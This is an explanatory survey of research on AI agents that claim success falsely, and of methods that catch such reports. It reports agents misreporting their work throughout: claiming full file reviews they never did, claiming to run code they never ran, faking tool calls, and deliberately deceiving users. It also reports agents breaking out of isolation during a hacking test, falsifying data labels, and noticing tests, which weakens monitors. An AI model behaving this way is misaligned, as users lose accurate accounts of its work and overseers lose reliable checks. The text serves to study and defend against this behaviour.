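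Agents that fail an easy task are less likely to admit it than agents that fail a hard one. This would be expected if agents take difficulty into account, since most of their work on easy tasks is right. Some of them also seem to have stopped too soon. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success made an average of 23 program calls, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure. On the hardest tasks, those that falsely reported success made more calls, averaging 51 compared with 34.

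### Why language-model judges missed false successes

A company that runs agents could have a second model read each transcript and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts. The best combination of model and prompt reached an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false reports of success from true ones, where 0.5 is chance. Simple text classifiers, which weigh how often words and two-word phrases occur, reached 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks they had not seen in training.

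Advani attributes the judges' errors to the agents' confident language. Three of the judges rated failed runs with confident closing messages as much more complete than failed runs in which the agent admitted failure. The closing message doesn't seem to be the main problem, though, because removing it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, hardly changed Llama 3.3's and made DeepSeek-R1's slightly worse. Giving Sonnet the full task requirements raised its score to 0.63. A wrong refund can look much like a right one in a transcript, so a judge has to work through the policy and the amounts to tell them apart, and these judges apparently did that badly. The judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

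The classifiers used labelled examples from the same benchmark to learn which wording and kinds of request tend to go with failure, and they don't verify anything. They did nearly as well without the closing message, so the clues are spread through the conversation. Their AUROC fell to 0.70 or less when they were trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the other way round.

Advani also reports that a classifier that flags 10% of runs for human review catches 72% of false successes, while the best judge catches only 13%. This comparison isn't fair to the judge. The share of false successes in a set of runs follows from the other figures:

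$$\text{share of false successes}=\frac{\text{share flagged}\times\text{precision}}{\text{share caught}}$$

Half of the runs that the classifier flagged were false successes, so false successes made up about 7% of the runs it was tested on (0.10 × 0.50/0.72). For the judge, 58% of flagged runs were false successes, so they made up about 45% of its test runs (0.10 × 0.58/0.13). Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of those runs could have caught only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes, so comparing the AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.83 is better.

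The judges' results on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54, are even harder to interpret. The judge had to say whether the agent completed the task, but all 200 runs in the test had failed, so it can't show whether a judge can tell a false success from a real one.

### Reviews that leave files unread

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al. (2026) compared what agents reported doing with what they had done, regardless of whether the work was correct. They gave agents folders of files to review, in tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service and vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. In the prompt, they asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. All the files in a task fit into each model's context, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

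A file counted as read if the agent or one of its subagents had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. A language model then compared the final report with the list of unread files and judged whether the agent had admitted not reading them, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a full review.

| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review | Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs |
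|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
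| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| All | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% | 80% |

Each model had 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews and had 40. A report counted as misleading if it did not mention the gap or claimed a full review. This happened in 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs.

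In 409 runs the agent made a false claim about its review, and in 213 it didn't mention that it had skipped files. Most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports didn't mention the skipped files, while all of Claude Opus 5's claimed a full review.

The researchers had planted defects in the files to measure how many an agent misses when it skips a file. Agents that read from every file missed 32% of the defects. Among agents that skipped files, those that didn't mention it missed 42%, those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%, and those that disclosed it missed 77%, though their users at least knew that the review was incomplete. Agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had seen all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the others.

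In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to divide the review among subagents and forbade others from doing so. Agents with subagents were more likely to read from every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, their reports were misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these agents may have been sincerely wrong, since an agent that doesn't check its subagents' summaries may believe that they covered the whole folder.

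A false claim is less excusable when the agent did the reading itself, because the evidence against the claim is in its context. The study is therefore better evidence about honesty than a failed task would be, but it doesn't prove that the agent knew its claim was false. A model can lose track of what it has opened during a long run, and the researchers defined overclaiming so that they wouldn't have to infer intent.

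These rates are also higher than one should expect in ordinary use. The researchers made the folders large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour, not of all sessions.

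### Claims about code that never ran

In April 2025, the research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code that it never ran. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may have helped with impossible tasks, but it evidently didn't carry over to these reviews, which were tedious but not impossible.

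A false claim about running code is hard to explain as a misjudged result, but the model might still be confused about what it did. Halstead and Westover looked for evidence of intent in the reasoning text of o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. They gave it code, asked for the result, and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They found that when such requests were difficult, the reasoning frequently showed that the model was deceiving the user on purpose. This is more direct evidence of dishonesty than any comparison of reports with outcomes, but the examples were selected and came from one model, so they don't show how common such deception is.

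Larger samples contain fabrication too. In *Failure as a Process*, agents failed and fabricated evidence of success in about 17% of all attempts.

Some agents have tampered with the record that would expose them. In 2026, OpenAI agents meant to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts. A transcript is therefore good evidence only if software outside the agent's control records it.

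### What developers measure

Anthropic and OpenAI now test for false reports before they release a model. For Google's Gemini, the rates above come from outside researchers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, measures how often the model's final report contradicts what it did during a training episode. On a shared set of training tasks, a classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Other recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%. The measure is called "lying about its own work", but it doesn't test whether the model meant to deceive.

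That 0.18% is far below the rates for file reviews, largely because it is a share of all training episodes, including those where the model did the work and had no skipped work to conceal. The classifier also flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rate is probably higher.

Anthropic separately scores "false completion claims", defined as saying that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Another Claude model scores about 4,100 simulated sessions for this and many other behaviours. Mythos 5.1 made fewer such claims than earlier models. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because many scenarios give the model no reason to make a false claim.

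Mythos 5.1 did much worse on a test for omissions in its reports. The solution to each coding task had been left somewhere in the project, such as in an earlier version of the code, and the model used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. This rate was lower than Claude Opus 5's and not significantly different from those of several other recent models. A report can leave out where the answer came from without contradicting anything the model did, so a classifier that looks for contradictions could easily miss the omission.

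A model can also improve greatly on one test and still do poorly on another. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's analysis of the June system card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6% for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. But 40 of Fable 5's 100 file reviews were misleading.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports rates of "coding deception", meaning misleading statements in the final response to a coding task. These include false reports of completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra and nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol, its direct successor. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions meant to prevent it, so the rates should be higher than in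 normal use.

Another test gives the model a question that would normally need a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

Outsiders can't always tell how such tests work. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers who say the Astra card doesn't always explain its evaluations properly. They cite an internal test of factual errors, for which the card doesn't even give the number of questions.

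To estimate how Astra behaves in real work, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra redo the last turn of each, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor flagged 13.62% of the tasks for low-severity misbehaviour, compared with 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives overclaiming success as a typical example, but the flags also cover other misbehaviour, so 13.62% is not the rate of false reports. The monitor also relied on the model's reasoning text, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the decrease could therefore be because the monitor had less evidence.

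Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When questioned afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction, which is hard to explain as an honest mistake. Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as substantial evidence that Astra is honest, partly because in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the effort setting, its reasoning contained references to being tested.

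## Methods that bring the agent's verdict closer to the truth

The software around an agent can refuse to accept a report that the work is done until the agent has looked at measurements of the finished work. This adds little overhead, and it prevented most false reports in an experiment with mechanical parts. Researchers have also changed what agents look for when they check, trained them to check better, and had a separate model decide whether the work is correct.

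### Measurements before claims

Rodrigues and colleagues ran the experiment on the 13 parts in their benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each attempted every part three times per condition, making 156 attempts per condition. In the baseline, the agent wrote the code for a part once and never ran it. If it believed the part met the specification, it added the word DONE and stated its confidence.

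In the main condition, the scaffold ran each version of the code and returned measurements of the part, including its outer dimensions, its volume and the radius, position and length of each hole. It never revealed the evaluator's tolerances or verdict, so the agent had to compare the measurements with the specification on its own. If the agent wrote DONE alongside new code, the scaffold rejected it and asked the agent to review the measurements of that code first.

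To find out whether this rule mattered, the researchers also ran a version that offered the same measurements but accepted DONE at any time.

| | No measurements | Measurements, no rule | Measurements and rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts, of 156 | 100 | 100 | 121 |
| Valid but wrong parts reported as done | 22 | 14 | 5 |
| Share of reports that were correct | 64.1% | 67.6% | 96.0% |

The middle row leaves out claims about code that crashed or built nothing usable. Agents without measurements claimed success 153 times. Of those claims, 98 were correct, 22 were wrong about a valid part, and 33 were made when there was no valid part. With the rule, agents made 126 claims, all about valid parts.

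Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the rule made the difference, not the feedback. The drop from 14 to 5 is only weak evidence for this (p = 0.056). For Qwen3.7-Max the number rose from zero to two, and the researchers tested Qwen and Sonnet without the rule three months after testing them with it. The rise in correct reports from 67.6% to 96.0% is much too large to be due to chance, but much of it probably comes from claims about code that built nothing. If agents without the rule claimed success on all 100 parts they got right, they made 148 claims, 34 of which were for code that produced no valid part.

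The rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of the feedback, because an agent that writes DONE beside its first draft ends the attempt before any measurements arrive. Agents without the rule built exactly as many correct parts as agents that never saw a measurement, so many of them probably stopped too early to benefit. The rule may work simply by making agents wait for the feedback. A version that made agents confirm each claim but showed them no measurements would test whether the rule has any effect by itself.

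An agent can also see the measurements and fail to act on them. DeepSeek-V3.2 built a bushing whose hole stopped at 15 mm instead of running the full 30 mm. The measurements showed the fault and the agent mentioned it in its last message, but it still ended that message with DONE, with a confidence of 0.60.

With measurements and the rule, expected calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.09. Two models also became better at giving higher confidence to correct parts than to incorrect ones, with AUROC rising from 0.72 to 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.65 to 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen3.7-Max's reports became more accurate, but it stated a confidence of 1.0 for every part, so its confidence was still useless for telling correct parts from incorrect ones.

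The method used 2,821 input tokens per attempt instead of 211, and about twice as much output. This is still little compute, but the method depends on having an exact way to measure the work. For software, the nearest equivalent is to require a test run after the last edit. Each of the four models in *RECREATIONWORLD* inspected its final version in fewer than half of its attempts, so this rule could change many runs.

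### Running code instead of imagining the result

Some coding methods have the model judge its program without running it. In CodeSIM (2025), the model works through its program in text, step by step, and decides whether the imagined output is right. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) gives an example in which a function should rotate a list. The model traced the code and concluded that its output was correct, but running the code showed a mismatch between [3, 1, 2] and [2, 3, 1].

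A test on a new input needs the correct output for comparison, which the model may not know. CodeSIM tried asking the model to predict outputs for extra inputs and keeping only the tests it generated twice, but performance fell by 9.3 percentage points. SolidCoder instead asks the model for properties that the output must have for any input. For example, a sorting function must return a list of the same length, in order and with the same items.

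Before planning a solution, the model names three inputs that might break a naive program. It then writes the program, traces it once as a quick filter, and writes a test meant to break it. The software runs the test in a sandbox. Any test the program fails joins a collection, and the program must pass the whole collection after every change, so a later repair can't bring back an earlier bug unnoticed.

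With GPT-4o, this method solved 77.0% of 165 competitive programming problems, compared with 72.7% for CodeSIM. It solved seven more problems and used about 50% more tokens. On an easier benchmark, it solved one more problem and used 97% more tokens.

Lee and Huang also removed one component at a time.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 77.0% |
| Traces the code instead of running tests | 69.1% |
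| Runs tests but looks only for crashes | 65.4% |
| Does not look for difficult inputs before planning | 53.3% |

Thinking about difficult inputs early mattered more than running the tests. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that models have trouble choosing inputs that expose a fault. But the drops don't show how much each component would add by itself, because the components evidently depend on one another. All five reduced versions, including the two not in the table, did worse than CodeSIM, which lacks several of the same components. The five drops also add up to 62.9 points, while the full system beats GPT-4o's direct answers by only 34.6.

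The model that writes the program also writes the properties, so the same misreading can still end up in both. Properties are also looser than exact answers, so a wrong program may satisfy them all.

### Looking for evidence against the work

Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent confirms the amount and finds the guest list on the invitation, so everything it checks supports the payment requests it is about to send. But one guest had cancelled by message, and the agent never looked for cancellations.

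*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BLACKSWAN, a method that interrupts an agent whenever it proposes an action that would change something, such as sending money or deleting a file. The model first states what the action should achieve. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong, each tied to a particular part of the code. Only once this list is final does the model look for evidence, using earlier results or new queries that change nothing. If the evidence confirms any of the listed errors, the agent has to propose a different action.

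Oh and colleagues tested this on 417 difficult tasks from the AppWorld benchmark of everyday tasks. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.5-27B completed 58.4% of them without checks and 84.7% with BLACKSWAN. ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence in favour of each action, reached 63.5% when the researchers rebuilt it and 69.8% in its original paper. With reasoning off, the model still completed 81.5% of the tasks using BLACKSWAN.

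The researchers then varied the question the model asked and whether it had to write down its concerns before checking.

| Question | Concerns written down first | Concerns formed while checking |
|---|---|---|
| What could make this action wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults made a difference only when the model had to commit to its suspicions before checking them. Oh and colleagues explain that when a model raises and checks concerns at the same time, it tends to raise those it expects to dismiss easily. Kaddour and colleagues also prompted their judges to look for bugs, but those judges could only read the code, while BLACKSWAN can query the applications.

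BLACKSWAN rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD. It was more selective at the final action, which ends the task, rejecting it in 20.7% of tasks that eventually failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. ACCORD rejected the final action slightly more often in successful tasks (4.1%) than in failed ones (1.8%). BLACKSWAN is clearly better at this check, but it didn't reject the final action in nearly four fifths of its failed tasks.

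It also left fewer required changes undone, 16.1 per 100 tasks compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. A check on proposed actions can't directly catch an action the agent never proposes, so the final check is the last chance to notice an omission.

On three of the four models tested, BLACKSWAN completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The fourth, GLM-5.3-Flash, completed 77.5% of the tasks unchecked and 83.5% with BLACKSWAN. The method can also get stuck on an ambiguous request, because it raises the same suspicion about every new proposal. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent ask the user when this happens.

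### Training an agent on its own drafts

All of these methods add work to every task. Training can instead change how the agent checks, so it needs no extra instructions later. Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models to catch and repair more of their own errors, using demonstrations of checking and repair by a stronger model, GLM-5.2.

The usual way to teach a weaker model, the student, to check its work is to record a stronger model, the teacher, solving whole tasks and train the student to imitate the recordings. But the recordings only show the teacher checking its own drafts, which probably contain fewer and subtler mistakes than the student's. The student therefore gets no examples of how to handle its own mistakes.

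In Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), the student model works alone until it has a candidate solution. The teacher model then takes over in the same environment, with the full record of the student's work and an instruction to check the candidate, repair any fault and check again. The researchers keep the run only if the result passes the official evaluator. They delete the instruction from the record, since the student won't have it later, and train the student to reproduce only the teacher's part. The student's part serves only as context, so the student doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

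The draft doesn't have to be wrong. If it is right, the teacher demonstrates how to confirm that and stop.

The researchers trained each student on about 7,500 such runs. For comparison, they trained a copy of each student on complete teacher recordings of the same tasks.

| Student | Terminal-Bench: before | Teacher's full runs | SCVD | SWE-bench Verified: before | Teacher's full runs | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
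| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On Terminal-Bench, SCVD raised accuracy by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. Training a model to imitate the teacher's full runs lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified, which uses a different kind of task and a different scaffold, and SCVD avoided most of that loss. Qwen3.5-9B lost almost 26 points there after training on full runs and only about two after SCVD.

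The average gain on Terminal-Bench was 12.73 points, of which 5.50 came from better first drafts rather than better checking, although the training never rewarded the drafts directly. The other 7.24 came from changes made after the first draft. This figure counts solutions that went from wrong to right, minus those that went from right to wrong, so it doesn't show whether the students became better at finding errors or only at fixing them.

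Luo and colleagues tested whether it matters which model writes the draft by training Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of runs in which GLM-5.2 did all the checking. Accuracy was 33.3% when Qwen3.5-9B wrote the drafts, about 31.5% to 32% when two larger Qwen models did, and 29.2% when GLM-5.2 did. The researchers expected this order, but results varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

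On tasks that all versions of a model could solve, the trained students took 12% to 36% fewer turns but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. They still processed slightly to moderately fewer tokens in total, because the model rereads the whole record at each turn. The method takes more resources earlier, when collecting thousands of runs on tasks that already have a trustworthy evaluator.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

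Training can also target the confidence an agent states. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many questions and the training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the agent loses nothing by stating 100% every time. Xuan and colleagues tested rewards that subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence, based on the Brier score:

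$$R = y - \lambda\,(q-y)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* is the stated probability, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, an agent that states 0.9 gets 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. Suppose its true chance of being right is *p*. Its average reward is then

$$p-\lambda\left[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\right]$$

which is highest when *q* equals *p*, so honesty is the best policy.

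The penalty can still discourage the agent from solving hard questions. With λ = 1, an agent with perfectly accurate confidence earns *p*² on average. Improving its chance on a hard question from 10% to 20% raises the average reward from 0.01 to 0.04, whereas a reward for correctness alone would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. With zero confidence, right and wrong answers both earn zero. An agent can therefore settle into giving poor answers and reporting low confidence in them.

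Xuan and colleagues reduced λ to 1/3 and also proposed a separate formula, the margin-separated calibration reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\left(1-(1-q)^2\right) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, whatever confidence the agent states. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that used a search tool to answer factual questions.

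| Reward | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

With the full penalty, the model identified its errors very reliably but made far more of them. The last two rewards preserved its accuracy and cut its calibration error by a little over 40%.

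When β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the margin-separated reward is exactly (1 + β) times the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β). With β = 1/2, for example, λ is 1/3. The researchers credit the strict separation between right and wrong answers, but the Brier reward with any λ below 1 also scores the worst right answer above the best wrong one. The two rewards differ by more than scale only if β₁ and β₂ differ, and then stating its true confidence no longer maximizes the agent's expected reward. If β₂ is twice β₁, an agent with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 33%.

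Xuan and colleagues also trained a mathematics agent that could run Python. Its calibration error fell from 0.69 to 0.57 on AIME 2024 and from 0.15 to 0.06 on the easier MATH-500. On AIME 2024, its AUROC rose only from 0.49 to 0.55, so its confidence was still almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. These rewards need questions with known answers, and they tested them only on models with three to seven billion parameters.

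### A separate checker and the errors it shares

A user who distrusts the agent's verdict can ask for a second one, but both checks may miss the same errors. The self-checks that Luo and colleagues measured missed about 39% of wrong solutions on average. If a second check misses 39% independently of the first, only about 15% (0.39 × 0.39) of wrong solutions are missed by both. If both checks rest on the same misreading, they miss the same solutions, and the share missed stays at 39%.

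Most pairs of checks fall somewhere between these extremes. If each check misses a share *m* of wrong solutions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 27%. A second check also rejects some correct solutions that the first one passed. If each check independently passes 90% of correct solutions, only 81% pass both.

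When an agent checks its own program, the check often repeats the program's errors. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, 249 programs for structural calculations failed the benchmark's checks. For 71 of them (28.5%), the agent had tested the program against reference calculations that contained the same unvalidated assumption or error.

Having a different author write a check doesn't guarantee that the check is independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a model reviewing code without a separate specification can only compare the code with itself. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's 1986 finding that separately written versions of a program tend to fail on the same inputs, which later theory explained by the fact that some inputs are hard for everybody. In the paper's own case, a satellite catalogue,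 two verification routes imported the same table of constants. They always gave a status code the same meaning, so comparing them could not expose a mistake in the table. The errors came to light only when a second pass went back to the source catalogues' own documentation.

Changing the form of the work, such as the language it is written in, can reduce shared errors somewhat. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 25.2% of pairs on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. When the two were in different languages, the figures fell to 21.9% and 5.7%. Many errors evidently come from the model's understanding of the task rather than the language it writes in.

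Another approach hides the original issue from part of the check. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes RETRACE, in which one stage uses the issue and the agent's trajectory to write out the reasoning behind the patch. Another stage receives only the patch and the trajectory, and infers what problem the patch appears to solve. The system compares the inferred problem with the real issue, then either submits the patch or returns it to the agent with revisions to make. RETRACE did better than Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own work, so the paper attributes the improvement to the new information and not just to extra computation.

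In the earlier example of a shop with free delivery on orders over 50 euros, the agent's code gave free delivery at exactly 50. A reader who had seen only the code would describe the rule as "50 euros or more", and comparing that description with the original rule could expose the misreading. The method should be less effective at catching a patch that addresses the right problem with faulty logic, because the two descriptions may then agree.

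Rodrigues and colleagues also tried a separate checker on their mechanical parts. One copy of a model planned the part, another wrote the code, and a third, the checker, compared the measurements with the specification. The checker approved 89 parts, of which 85 were right. Its approvals were about as reliable as the claims of the agents that had to see measurements before claiming success, but those agents made more claims (126, of which 121 were right). Of the valid parts the checker did not approve, three were wrong and 11 were right. Most failed attempts produced no valid part to judge, perhaps because the copy that wrote the code received the checker's comments instead of the measurements.

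Training a model specifically to check solutions can help. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to judge mathematical solutions in two passes, both of which can run Python. One pass follows the solution from the premises to the answer, and the other works back from the answer to see whether it meets every condition in the problem. When the verifier chose among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, 79.0% of its choices were right, compared with 72.4% for the same base model without the training and the two passes. The paper's headline gain of 25.2 points is over a different and much weaker verifier. Each judgment used 8,349 tokens instead of 2,560 and took nearly three times as long. The verifier made only 1.6 tool calls per judgment on average, so most of the checking was still reasoning in words.

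Checking everything is often not worth the cost. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the small model picks the best. This method is used to choose the agent's next step rather than to judge the finished patch, but it allows a direct comparison of costs. The table shows results for MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

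| Method | Tasks solved | Cost compared with no checks |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Agent compares alternatives at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Agent chooses among three complete attempts | 75.9% | 3.50 |
| Small model checks selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 |

The small model triggered a comparison at only 3.43% of the steps. With a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method raised the share of solved tasks from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. MiniMax solved about nine more tasks out of 500 with the method. Results for the same method varied by around one percentage point between runs, so this gain is probably real but small. The researchers also chose the threshold for MiniMax using 202 of the same tasks, and they count the cost of running the small model as zero.

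In a preliminary test, Zou and colleagues had MiniMax compare alternatives only when it was about to finish. This affected 4% of the steps, cost 1.29 times as much as the original, and raised the score to 76.6%, slightly higher than comparing at every step. Telling the agent about the verifier and asking it for varied proposals lowered the score to about 70%, apparently because proposing alternatives disrupted the agent's own way of exploring and repairing the code.

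MiniMax, judging its own three complete attempts, picked a correct one in 75.9% of tasks. A perfect judge would have gained much more from them, because at least one was correct in 82.2% of tasks.

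## What the gap means for long tasks and delegated work

No method catches every error, and the errors that remain do more damage in longer tasks. A long task may succeed only if nearly every step is right, and the person who delegated it sees few of those steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

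### Twenty steps at 95%

Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the agent gets all 20 right in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰).

Now suppose the agent checks every step. It detects a share *d* of its wrong steps and repairs a share *r* of those it detects. If it first gets each step right with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* steps are right in the end is

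$$\bigl[1-(1-p)(1-dr)\bigr]^n$$

The table uses the average rates that Luo and colleagues measured, 61.43% for detection and 49.36% for repair.

| Checks on each step | Wrong steps left, per 100 | Runs with all 20 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 36% |
| Measured detection and repair | 3.5 | 49% |
| Measured detection, perfect repair | 1.9 | 68% |
| Perfect detection, measured repair | 2.5 | 60% |

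Ordinary self-checks help, but about half of the runs still go wrong. Perfect repair helps more than perfect detection here because the average agent repairs errors less reliably than it detects them. For a strong model, perfect detection helps more. GLM-5.2 caught 54% of its wrong solutions and repaired about 76% of the errors it caught, so about 78% of its runs would succeed with perfect detection, but only 63% with perfect repair.

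The calculation applies rates for whole solutions to single steps. A wrong step may be easier to catch than a wrong solution because there is less to inspect, or harder because there is nothing to test yet.

It also assumes that false alarms do no harm. If 95% of steps are correct, a check that flags 10% of the correct ones would produce about three false warnings for every real one. If the agent then broke one in ten of these wrongly flagged steps, only 40% of runs would be fully correct instead of 49%. If it broke about one in six, checking would bring no benefit.

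The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks, so more runs have none. If half of the runs have a step accuracy of 99% and the other half 91%, the average is still 95%, but 48% of runs are fully correct without any checks. But one mistake may make the next more likely.

### Whether earlier errors make later ones likelier

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

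Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a history of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Larger models lost less accuracy when the history was long, but size did not reduce the effect of errors in it.

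Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents reason before they act, so they may be less vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may still be acting on the same false assumption that caused it the first time.

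Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, but only because the latest total is all this task requires.

Looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers were both nearly error-free when the researchers tested them separately, so the main difficulty was keeping track of the total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) supports this conclusion. When a model had to write down a counter and read it back at every step, inserted blocks of text harmed the counter far more than they harmed the work on each item.

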